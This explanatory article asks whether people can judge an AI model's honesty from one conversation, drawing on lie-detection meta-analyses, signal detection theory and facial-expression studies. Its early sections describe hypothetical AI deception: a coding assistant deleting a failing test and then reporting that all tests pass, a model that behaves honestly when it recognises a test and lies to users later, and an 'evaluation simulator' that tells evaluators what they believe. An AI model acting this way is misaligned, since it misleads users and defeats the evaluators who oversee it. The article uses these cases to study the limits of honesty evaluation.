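# Can people tell from a first conversation whether an AI model is honest?

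## What a human-judged honesty evaluation tries to establish

An honesty evaluation is meant to show whether an AI model says what it believes, not whether what it says is correct. Developers and outside researchers run these tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because people act on what these systems tell them. Software scores many of the tests, but in others a person judges the model's honesty after talking to it or reading what it wrote.

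Suppose a woman chats with a model for ten minutes. She asks about a medicine, a news story and the model's own abilities, gets clear answers, and ticks a box marked "honest". She is the judge, the person who decides whether a speaker is being honest, and the model is the target. Her verdict comes from a first encounter, because she has never dealt with this model before and has no record of its conduct. What could her verdict show about the model's honesty?

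### Three claims behind one tick

A mark of "honest" might mean that a particular statement was honest; for example, that the model believed a medicine was safe to take with alcohol when it said so. It might mean that the model was honest throughout the conversation, which requires more than honest statements, since a speaker can also mislead by leaving things out. Or it might mean that the model is disposed to be honest in use, with other people, on other subjects, and in situations where it could gain from a falsehood.

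Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally make nearly the same distinctions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is honest if it reports what is most probable according to the agent's own beliefs. A policy, the rule that turns inputs into answers, is honest if every answer it outputs is honest. An agent is honest only if its policies are honest under every distribution of inputs, including inputs unlike any in its training. A ten-minute chat can't establish even that a policy is honest, because it samples only a handful of the answers the policy would give.

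A hospital that wants to let patients use the model needs to know how it will behave over the next million conversations, so a certificate of honesty has to describe the model's general disposition to be honest. The judge has to infer that disposition from some statements in one ten-minute conversation, and the inference can go wrong at several points.

A model may seem honest in a first conversation because it had no occasion to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways under specific conditions. If the conditions that bring out lying never arose in the chat, the model's good conduct is little or no evidence that it is honest.

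The chat may also be unlike real use. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish evaluating a whole system from evaluating single statements, and they ask that the test inputs closely match those the system will receive in use. Hired testers would have to behave exactly as ordinary users do, which is hard to arrange for open-ended conversation. If automated testers behaved differently from people, a system could be truthful during certification and lie to real users afterwards. The same could happen with human testers if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be in a test. A developer might also submit one system for certification and deploy another.

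The judge's own limits create a harder problem. Friedl and colleagues describe an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator will take to be true. It gives the same answers as an honest agent that knows its subject whenever the evaluator's beliefs are correct. When the evaluator is mistaken, the two agents' answers differ, and the evaluator will prefer the simulator's. A judge who asks only questions she can check herself therefore cannot tell the two apart, however many she asks.

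### Honesty is not accuracy

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. By this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, for example, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, when he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards find him.

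The reverse case, a false statement made sincerely, is more common. A politician who says the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if the enemy has none. A language model makes the same kind of sincere error when it repeats an outdated medicine dose from its training data as the best answer it has.

Correct answers can mislead too. In an example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Similarly, a coding assistant could delete a failing test and then, when a user asks whether the program works, reply that every test in the suite passes. Neither Mary nor the assistant lied, but both practised deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief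 through a lie, an omission or a misleading truth.

Ren and colleagues define honesty as whether a model's statement matches its belief, and accuracy as whether its belief matches the facts. They criticize developers for often presenting accuracy tests as honesty tests, which makes a more knowledgeable model look more honest. A human judge can confuse the two in the same way. If she looks up the medicine afterwards and finds the answer wrong, she has learned something about the model's knowledge, but not whether it believed what it wrote.

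Comparing what a model says with what it believes requires knowing its beliefs, which researchers have ways of estimating but a conversation does not show. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers lack insight into a model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an assessor can check against the world without determining what the systems believe. They add that a rule rewarding only honesty could backfire, because a system under pressure to say something false might come to believe it and would then pass. Their proposal answers a different question from the judge's, however, since a model that rarely says anything false may still choose its few falsehoods carefully.

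Whoever writes the judge's instructions also has to decide which conduct counts as dishonest. The MASK test covers explicit falsehoods and leaves out omissions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, is stricter. It rules out false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. The deleted test would pass the first standard but violate the second. The document also exempts performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view, so a model isn't lying when it plays a villain or writes a one-sided essay at the user's request. Without guidance on these points, two judges can agree on everything that happened in a conversation and still give opposite verdicts.

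### What the judge can see

The simplest format shows a judge one request and one reply. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception in language models, people labelled replies as deceptive, not deceptive or unclear, and the researchers used the majority label as their reference. A judge can study the wording and compare it with what she already knows, but she cannot see how the model answered the same question for somebody else or ask it what it meant. The researchers caution, about the software graders they also used, that agreement does not establish accuracy without ground truth, which here means knowledge, independent of the judge, of whether the model was deceiving. The same applies to human judges, so a second opinion settles little.

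Transcripts and work records give readers more evidence. They can compare early remarks with later ones, and sometimes they can read the model's written reasoning, which many models produce before they answer. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test built on software tasks, relies on this kind of evidence. For one of its two categories, annotators had to decide whether the model had recognised that a task was infeasible, or that its constraints conflicted, and had still given a misleading final answer. If a model notes partway through that the task can't be done and then reports success, readers can see a contradiction that the final message alone would not reveal. But readers are limited to what the record contains. Some developers withhold the reasoning, and readers can't fill gaps by asking the model their own questions.

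The benchmark's other category measures whether the model gave substantive help towards a deceptive aim, even if it added warnings. A model can help a user deceive a third party while being open with the user. Anthropic treats such help under its rules on avoiding harm and applies its honesty rules only to Claude's own assertions. An evaluation that combines the two categories therefore measures more than honesty.

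Live chat lets the judge choose the questions. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a web game in which a player questions two agents, knowing that exactly one has permission to deceive, and must identify it before the turns run out. The woman with the tick box has a harder job because she has no second model for comparison and hasn't been told how likely deception is. She can follow up on odd answers, but the target can use her questions to tailor its replies to her. She also sees its answers only on the topics she thinks to raise in ten minutes.

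A long interrogation gives the judge time to return to a subject an hour later, ask for details that the model would have to invent if its account were false, and confront it with documents. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system about its own earlier answers, for instance "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" They would then require the system not to lie to defend any mistake it has made. The judge gets more answers to compare, but consistent answers may be lies, and she still cannot see what the model does when nobody is questioning it. A long interrogation can also be a first encounter, if the judge has had no earlier contact with the model and has no record of it.

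### Hits, false alarms and the judge's lean

To find out how good a judge is, researchers need to test them on both models known to be honest and models known to be dishonest. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says they recognize every one. Their perfect score could come from an excellent memory or from saying yes to everything, and researchers could tell which only by mixing in new faces. Similarly, a judge who has met only honest models can call all of them honest and make no mistakes, even if they couldn't recognize a dishonest one.

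Suppose, then, that a judge reads 100 lies and 100 truths in random order and sorts them. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 (hits) | 60 (misses) | 100 |
| Truths | 20 (false alarms) | 80 (truths accepted) | 100 |

Wright, Berry and Bird set out this scoring method for deception research in *Deceptively simple* (2013). The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, here 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that she calls lies, here 20%. She called 140 of the 200 statements true, although only 100 were. This tendency to call statements true more often than false is known as truth bias.

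Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", describes how well she separates lies from truths whichever way she leans. The theory behind it supposes that each statement leaves her with some impression of deceptiveness, stronger on average for lies, but varying so much that the two sets of impressions overlap. She says "lie" whenever the impression passes a threshold of her own choosing. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′:

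d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For this judge, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.59. A d′ of zero would mean the judge was guessing. In Wixted's example, a person who gets 84% of each kind of item right has a d′ of 2.

A more suspicious judge calls 80 of the 100 lies false, but also 60 of the 100 truths. Her d′ is also 0.59, because she has the same ability and only a lower threshold for calling something a lie. Both judges are right 120 times out of 200, so in this example percent correct also rates them as equally able.

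It stops doing so once the base rate (the share of statements or conversations that are deceptive) changes. If each judge keeps her two rates and reads 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, the trusting judge catches 20 lies and accepts 760 truths, so she is 78% correct. The suspicious judge catches 40 lies but accepts only 380 truths, so she is 42% correct. Somebody who called every statement true without reading it would score 95%. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* gives the same reason for using d′: lies made up about a quarter of the trials in two of its experiments, so a participant who always answered "honest" would have been right 75% of the time.

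Small tests can produce scores of 0% or 100%, where z is undefined. If a judge catches all 25 lies, Wixted corrects the score to 24.5 out of 25, reasoning that a longer test would probably have produced a miss. When many judges score 0% or 100%, Wixted blames the procedure, which may be too easy or have too few trials.

The rows of such a table can hold statements, whole conversations or models, and a hit rate measured on one does not carry over to another. The woman's tick would count as evidence about disposition only if somebody knew how accurately she judges many models, some disposed to honesty in use and some not, with the difference established independently of her opinion. Her ten-minute conversation adds one count to the "true" column, and without ground truth nobody can say which row it belongs in.

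## How well strangers tell lies from truths

In experiments with human speakers, psychologists usually decide who lies, so they can count lies and truths separately. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

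The conditions were close to those of a first encounter. Most judges knew nothing about the people they were judging, and they had to decide on the spot without training, a polygraph or any other aid. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements of about 52 seconds, each made by a different person. Most judges watched recordings with sound. Bond and DePaulo left out judgements of emotion. They also checked whether journals had favoured striking results, and found almost the same accuracy in published studies (53.2%) as in unpublished ones (53.8%).

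Few groups of judges did much better than average. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgements, while the largest studies had results near the overall average, so Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional 70% to chance. Judging someone in person doesn't seem to change accuracy much. In *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception* (2020), pairs of people sat face to face, and the judges were right 56% of the time, with 59% for truths and 53% for lies.

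### How much of the 61% is skill

The judges in these studies were slightly better than chance at recognizing both truths and lies. They were right about more of the truths because they called about 57% of all statements true. Someone who said "true" 57% of the time at random would be right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. The judges did only 4 points better on each.

The same conclusion follows from d′. The hit rate is 0.47, and since judges accepted 61% of truths, the false-alarm rate is 0.39.

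d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

The average judge has a d′ of 0.20, compared with 0.59 for the invented judge in the earlier example. At 0.20, the impressions made by lies and truths overlap by about 92%. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would set her threshold halfway between the average impressions of lies and truths, and would get 54% of each right. The average judge's threshold is 0.18 standard deviations above that midpoint, so she needs a stronger impression of deceptiveness before she says "lie". She gets 61% of truths right, which is 11 points above guessing. Skill accounts for about 4 of those points and truth bias for about 7. The same bias lowers her score on lies by about 7 points.

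A verdict of "true" is weak evidence that the speaker was honest. Bond and DePaulo found that when judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths, 54% of their "true" verdicts were correct, compared with 56% of their "lie" verdicts.

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. The figure of 0.20 comes from the rounded overall percentages, and without rounding it would be 0.23. They also report a standardised effect, d, of about 0.40, which is a different measure from d′. It is the difference between judgements of truths and judgements of lies, divided by a standard deviation taken across judges. Because judges resemble one another, even a small average ability gives a fairly large d, and 0.40 is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Treating 0.40 as d′ would imply that an unbiased judge is right 58% of the time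 instead of 54%.

Judges don't tell lies from truths any better when they rate honesty on a scale with several points. Their d was 0.34, compared with 0.41 for judges who chose between "lie" and "truth".

### Accuracy depends on how many statements are lies

People judge truths more accurately than lies, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the "veracity effect." As he explains in *Deception and Deception Detection*, overall accuracy therefore depends on the base rate of lies. Predicted accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of statements that are true, plus the accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. The average judge correctly identifies 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so if 1% of statements are lies, that judge will be right 0.99 × 61% + 0.01 × 47% = 60.9% of the time.

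| Share of statements that are lies | Average judge | Judge with the same d′ and no lean | Person who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9% | 54% | 99% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 54% | 10% |

The average judge is equally bad at telling lies from truths in all three rows, so readers can learn very little from a reported accuracy of 61% unless they also know the base rate.

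The 54% accuracy figure depends partly on how many lies researchers chose to include. In 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses their data to examine the truth bias, the veracity effect and the effects of the 50–50 mix. Levine argues that averaging across truths and lies can mislead because accuracy differs between the two, and that a result obtained with one proportion of lies does not carry over to another.

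The table assumes that judges stay just as trusting as lies become more common. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, since people have some idea of where to expect deception. Liars also have some idea of where people expect it, so those who can choose where to lie have reason to do so where people are most trusting.

### Why people lean towards belief

Levine explains this with truth-default theory, in which people normally presume that others are honest, often without considering that they might not be. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. But it also leaves people open to occasional deceit.

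Listeners give up the presumption only when something dislodges it, which the theory calls a trigger. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (2024), a review of research on deception and autism, describes the steps. A strong enough trigger, such as several apparent signs of deception, makes the listener suspicious, and she starts to examine what the speaker says. If her suspicion passes a further threshold, she decides that the speaker is lying, and if it doesn't, she goes back to believing the speaker.

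Bond and DePaulo think their figure of 57% may understate how trusting people are in daily life, because asking participants whether someone is lying raises the possibility of a lie. But in Levine's first experiment on the subject, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious tended to answer "true".

The woman with the tick box is in the same position as these participants because her instructions tell her to think about honesty. Ordinary users have no such instructions. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that people do not consider whether information is true unless something triggers them to. If so, users will probably miss even more falsehoods than the judges in an evaluation do.

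Bond and DePaulo point out that the people being judged try to seem honest, and the high share of "true" verdicts may also partly reflect their success. According to *The Source of the Truth Bias*, people under time pressure are more likely to believe what they are told, and interrupting them while they decide whether a smile is genuine makes them more likely to accept it as genuine.

Talking to the target seems to make judges more trusting. Judges who talked with the target themselves called 65% of statements true, while those who watched someone else's conversation called 56% true. These figures come from different studies, but in controlled experiments, conversation partners were also more trusting than onlookers. The two groups did not reliably differ in how well they told lies from truths. People may therefore be more likely to judge an AI model honest after chatting with it than after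 reading a transcript of the same chat, without being any better at telling whether it is.

Recruiting suspicious judges would probably reduce missed lies only by increasing the number of truths judged to be lies, as in the invented example. Among Bond and DePaulo's groups, those that did better on lies tended to do worse on truths, with a correlation of −0.53. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) describes large replication studies in which people's general trust in others was related to their truth bias but not to their accuracy.

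### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges might fail because they look for the wrong signs of lying, such as shifty eyes, or because lying produces few signs that anyone could use. Training could fix the first problem but would do little about the second. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses.

Researchers have used the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to study how people judge lies. A judge cannot observe deception directly, so she infers it from cues, such as how detailed a story is. For each cue, researchers can measure how strongly it correlates with actual lying and with judges' suspicions. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The amount of detail in a story has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with suspicion. Judges are therefore right to trust detailed stories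 more, but they give detail more weight than it deserves.

Hartwig and Bond compared how 57 cues correlated with lying and with judges' verdicts. The two sets of correlations largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.59, which suggests that people mostly do not rely on the wrong cues. In the 25 sets of targets for which researchers had measured both in the same study, the correlation was 0.72. The larger difference was in strength, since the average cue had a correlation of about 0.09 with lying and about 0.25 with judges' verdicts, ignoring direction.

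People are poor at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In 51 of 58 countries, people named gaze behaviour, such as looking away, more often than any other sign of lying. Yet eye contact was only weakly related to people's actual verdicts (−0.15). An evaluator who asks judges to explain their verdicts may therefore learn more about popular beliefs than about how the judges decided.

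How competent the speaker seemed mattered far more. It had a correlation of −0.59 with judgements of deception, the strongest of any cue, but only −0.02 with actual deception, although that last figure comes from just three small studies. In this case, judges do seem to rely on a nearly useless cue. This exception is worrying for anyone who evaluates language models, since a fluent model can easily seem competent.

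Hartwig and Bond then combined the cues and split judges' accuracy into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judges' verdicts correlate with actual deception at 0.21, which is equivalent to the standardised effect of about 0.40. Together, the cues predict lying with a correlation of 0.36 and the judges' verdicts with a correlation of 0.63. The two sets of predictions correlate at 0.93. These figures suggest that judges do badly mainly because the cues are weak, and hardly at all because they rely on the wrong ones.

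The 0.93 match is less reliable than it looks. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it in individual studies, so they calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the product of 0.36 and 0.63, which guarantees that the equation balances. They also assumed that what the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to what they fail to explain about the verdicts. If the two are slightly related, as they are in research on other kinds of judgement, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, 0.36 is the smallest factor. A judge who used these cues perfectly and consistently would reach a correlation of only 0.36, whereas cues in other fields typically predict what people are trying to judge with a correlation of 0.80.

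Stel and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that distrust makes people deliberate, which leads them to rely on mistaken ideas about how liars behave and so to recognise fewer truths. Levine (2021) replies in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that most supposed signs of lying carry no information. A judge who relies on a useless sign is only guessing, and would do worse than chance only if the sign pointed the wrong way. Levine does expect deliberation to help when the content of a message gives real evidence.

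People may also sense more than their verdicts reveal. In an opinion article, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) reason that if deceit has long been a threat, evolution should have given people some ability to detect it, and note that the 54% figure comes from experiments that asked people directly who was lying. Hartwig and Bond mention a study of close relationships in which judges felt more suspicious during lies even though their verdicts were inaccurate. They recommend more research on intuition but don't expect large gains, because intuitive judgments must rely on the same weak cues.

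Training people to detect lies has achieved little, as one would expect if the cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond report that teaching people the real signs of lying helped slightly or not at all, and in one study a fake course improved performance slightly, as a real one did. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people about 17 features of what speakers say, such as contradictions and amount of detail. On average, participants knew how 5.5 of the 17 relate to lying. Those who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but rated lies about the same as other participants did (0.01).

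Bogaard and colleagues also randomly assigned people to watch a video, hear a recording or read a transcript of the same statements, and found no reliable difference in accuracy. Bond and DePaulo had found that people did about as well with transcripts as with sound, and worse only with silent video, where they were right 50.5% of the time. Someone judging a chatbot from its text is therefore probably not much worse off for lacking a face or voice to judge. But the weak verbal signs of human lying may not apply to a chatbot, since a model can produce detailed, coherent falsehoods as easily as detailed, coherent truths.

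### Judges are alike, but targets differ

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges barely differ in their ability to detect lies, so an evaluator is unlikely to find gifted lie detectors to recruit. The people being judged differ much more in credibility, meaning how readily others believe them whether or not they are lying. Whether someone is believed therefore depends more on the speaker than on the judge.

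Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts and other people judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. The difference was only 0.025 standard deviations, in favour of the non-experts. Across all studies, the experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. They called fewer statements true than others did (52% against 56%), but their accuracy was still below 55%. These experts mostly watched recordings, but Levine argues that real expertise lies in drawing out informative answers.

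Levine attributes both the 54% accuracy rate and its stability to differences between the people being judged. Some people seem honest and others don't, because of a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, and for most people this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. A small minority are such bad liars that they usually give themselves away. Suppose that judges can always tell whether 8 speakers in every 100 are lying and have to guess about the other 92. They will be right about all 8 and about half of the 92, which makes 54. Judges could therefore score above chance as a group while only guessing about most speakers.

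Judges' average accuracy across thousands of human speakers is a poor guide to how well they can judge a particular speaker. If a model happens to seem honest, nearly every judge may believe both its lies and its truths, and asking more judges won't remove an error they all share.

### Are laboratory lies too easy to tell?

Critics object that the lies in these experiments are trivial. A student who lies because an experimenter asked her to has little to fear from being caught, so she may not show the strain that would give away a criminal. Bond and DePaulo could test this because some experiments gave the people being judged a reason to succeed. In 20 studies that directly compared motivated and unmotivated people, judges did slightly better with the motivated ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature, though, accuracy was 53.4% without special motivation and 53.9% with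 it.

Motivation had a clearer effect on credibility. Judges called 57% of statements true when the speaker had no special motivation, but only 53% when the speaker did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief resemble the stereotype of a liar, even when they are telling the truth. Higher stakes can therefore make judges more suspicious without making them much better at detecting lies.

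Researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to romantic partners and deceit during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies and for lies that nobody had authorised. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos about news events, half of them false. The researchers rewarded the students for being convincing and paid the viewers for guessing correctly, but the viewers still did little better than chance. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones.

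Hartwig and Bond take more seriously the complaint that liars in laboratory studies are rarely challenged. In most studies nobody asks them about particular details or confronts them with outside evidence, so they can get by with a simple story. Skilled interviewers can make lies easier to recognise by asking for details and presenting evidence, and the low accuracy of passive judges is not evidence against these methods.

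Bond and DePaulo caution that experimenters make every participant lie, including people who would normally refuse, which removes any clue that a judge might get from a person's character. Experimenters also hide the speaker's motives and demand an immediate verdict. A ten-minute chat with an unfamiliar model has many of the same limits. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They say they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence, another person's account or a confession.

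## Judging sincerity from emotion and manner

The 54% average for detecting lies comes from studies of statements, but people also judge sincerity by whether a speaker seems to feel the emotion they show. A shop assistant may smile at a customer without feeling pleased, and a man may pretend to be sad to get help. To test how well observers can tell, researchers need expressions they know to be genuine or faked. They obtain these in several ways, and the method affects the results.

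### Where the real and feigned faces come from

Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021) explain in *Expression Authenticity* that some researchers select the faces for their tests by appearance. These researchers might count a smile as genuine if it includes the Duchenne marker, a contraction of the muscle around the eyes that wrinkles the skin there. But some people can contract that muscle at will, so an actor can produce a smile that counts as genuine without feeling happy. A viewer can therefore score well on such a test by recognising a facial pattern, without being able to recognise a feeling. Zloteanu and Krumhuber add that research has found no strong evidence that certain muscles move only with real emotion.

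Other researchers classify an expression by what produced it. They call it genuine if the person was reacting to something that provokes the emotion, and deliberate if there was no such trigger. This rule is hard to apply when an expression is a mix of the two, as when someone is amused but laughs harder than usual because friends are present.

People also fake expressions in different ways. They may pose one because a researcher tells them to move particular muscles or to show an emotion. They may improvise one from their own idea of what surprise or fear looks like, which can come out exaggerated. Or they may rehearse one by feeling the real emotion and then reproducing the expression while they still remember how it felt, which a judge who can spot posed expressions could easily miss.

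### The jack-in-the-box experiment

In *Detecting Genuine and Deliberate Displays of Surprise in Static and Dynamic Faces*, Zloteanu, Krumhuber and Richardson (2018) compared improvised and rehearsed fakes with real surprise. They filmed 39 students turning the wheel of a jack-in-the-box, 13 in each condition. In the genuine condition, the toy popped out, and nobody had told the students what it would do or which emotion the researchers were studying. In the improvised condition, the researchers disabled the toy and used a tablet to play the same melody with a countdown. The students acted surprised when the word "NOW" appeared. In the rehearsed condition, students first used the working toy, then repeated their reaction on the tablet's cue.

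The judges were 89 people recruited online. Forty-three watched silent clips of about ten seconds, and the other 46 saw a single frame from each clip, taken at the peak of the expression. The judges knew that some students were reacting to the toy and others were pretending. They rated each face on a five-point scale from −2 (certain that there was no toy) to +2 (certain that there was one), with "not sure" in the middle. Any answer on the correct side of the middle counted as right.

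| Expression | Judged correctly | Average rating, moving | Average rating, still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 57.9% | +0.53 | +0.29 |
| Improvised | 41.5% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| Rehearsed | 37.9% | +0.01 | +0.08 |

Zloteanu and colleagues set chance at 33.3%, because a judge could answer "toy", "no toy" or "not sure". By that standard, the judges beat chance on genuine and improvised surprise but not on rehearsed surprise. That standard is low, because two of the five points on the scale counted as correct for any given face. Someone choosing points at random would be right 40% of the time, and the judges clearly beat that only on genuine faces. They averaged 46% overall, while a judge who called every face fake would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the faces were fake.

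People did better by their ratings. Those who watched moving clips rated genuine surprise highest, improvised surprise lowest, and rehearsed surprise in between, almost exactly at "not sure". They noticed a difference, but not enough to rate the rehearsed surprise as fake. Much of this ability disappeared with still frames. Improvised surprise then looked as genuine as real surprise, and overall accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower than with moving clips.

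Viewers' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes. Among those who saw the moving clips, confidence averaged 3.8 out of 5 for genuine faces and 3.6 for rehearsed ones, although they were wrong or unsure about most of the rehearsed ones. The experiment used different students in each condition, and some people look sincere whatever they feel. With only 13 faces of each kind, a few unusually good or bad actors could have shifted the averages.

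### Why other studies find better detection

Dawel, Palermo and colleagues (2015) found that adults were much better at detecting faked happiness than faked sadness or fear, in *Children can discriminate the authenticity of happy but not sad or fearful facial expressions*. They showed 57 adults two photographs of the same woman, one after the other, and asked in which one she was only pretending. The adults chose correctly on 89% of trials with happy faces, 68% with sad faces and 43% with fearful faces. The score for fear was not reliably different from the 50% expected from guessing.

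For the genuine photographs, the women looked at emotional pictures, listened to sounds such as a baby laughing, or remembered an emotional event, then confirmed that they felt the emotion. For the pretend ones, they smiled as if for a licence photo or faked sadness or fear.

The adults tended to pick the stronger expression as the real one. That works for these smiles, which 26 of the same adults rated as more intense when genuine (7.2 out of 9) than when pretend (5.3). It fails for fear, where the pretend faces were rated more intense (6.3 against 5.1). The sad faces did not reliably differ in intensity, so the 0.68 for sadness is better evidence than the 0.89 for smiles that adults can pick up something besides intensity. But there were only four pairs of photographs for each emotion, and a different four might have given different scores.

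Choosing between two faces is also easier than judging one. In signal detection theory, sensitivity in a two-way choice is

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

which gives 1.73 for happy faces and 0.66 for sad ones. An unbiased judge with those sensitivities who saw one face at a time would be right about 81% and 63% of the time. Both figures are well above the d′ of 0.20 for lies, but the woman with the tick box has no second face, or second model, to compare.

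Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions*, object that the people in these photographs knew they were there to supply expressions, which may have affected even the "genuine" ones. They instead used secret recordings of people alone, watching films that provoke amusement, surprise, disgust or sadness. The people were asked for consent afterwards, and they also expressed each emotion on instruction.

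Fifty-eight viewers then judged whether each person was feeling the emotion. When the faces were moving, viewers judged 75% of the genuine expressions and 31% of the posed ones to be felt, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2. When the faces were still, the figures were 66% and 59%, a d′ of about 0.2, which is no better than people do at detecting lies. For disgust, the still posed faces seemed more sincere than the genuine ones.

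This is the strongest evidence against the claim that people detect feigned emotion poorly. For surprise, viewers of the moving clips accepted 75% of genuine expressions as genuine and only 23% of posed ones. The jack-in-the-box judges found surprise much harder. One likely reason is that Namba and colleagues' posers were told to express an emotion, but weren't trying to fool anyone and had no fresh experience to copy. Viewers said that posed faces were *showing* the emotion more often than genuine faces were (88% against 78%), so the poses conveyed the emotion clearly but didn't look felt. The test also used only two people for each emotion, and the researchers had chosen typical examples of each expression.

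People are therefore poor at detecting faked emotion when they judge rehearsed surprise, fear, or most still images. They do better with smiles and with plainly posed faces in motion. However, anyone who wants to deceive them has reason to prepare the more convincing kind of fake.

### First impressions of character

Someone who calls a model honest is judging its character as well as its sincerity at one moment. Carney, Colvin and Hall, in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, tested how accurately strangers can judge a person's character from a "thin slice", a short excerpt of behaviour. They recorded pairs of students getting acquainted for five minutes and chose 30 of the students for judges to rate. Each of 334 judges watched ten of these students, for between 5 seconds and the full 5 minutes. The researchers defined accuracy as the correlation between a judge's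 ratings and an independent measure of the same quality.

| Quality judged | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Negative emotion | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Positive emotion | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
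| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

More time helped people judge extraversion and conscientiousness, but not intelligence. Most of the gain came in the first minute. Excerpts from the third or fifth minute were generally more revealing than excerpts from the first, perhaps because strangers start out nervous.

Honesty was not among the eight qualities. The closest was agreeableness, which judges rated with words such as "kind" and "trusting", and it was the hardest to read overall. That makes sense if most students try to be pleasant to a stranger, however they usually behave. The emotion results are also weak evidence of whether judges can detect sincerity, because the independent measure was what trained coders saw in the videos. If a student convincingly faked cheerfulness, both the judges and the coders would have rated the student as cheerful, and the judges would have been scored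 as accurate.

*Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, by Rule, Krendl and colleagues, reports a test of whether people can recognize cheaters from photographs. The researchers gave 46 students a five-minute test with a supposed $100 prize for the best score, left each one alone with a kitchen timer, and watched through a one-way mirror hidden behind blinds. Twenty-six students cheated by working after the bell. Fifty students at another university then rated photographs of the test-takers' faces. Their ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the person had cheated. A separate group, asked how likely each person was to cheat on a test, did no better. Ratings from the same photographs were somewhat more accurate for extraversion (0.30) and test performance (0.28, just short of the usual standard for statistical reliability).

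The raters as a group nevertheless gave consistent judgments of who looked trustworthy. The reliability of their average rating was 0.92, so another panel of 50 would probably rank the faces in nearly the same order. Individual raters agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.20 between pairs. Averaging over 50 people removes most of their individual quirks, so the average ratings of larger panels can agree more closely without being more accurate.

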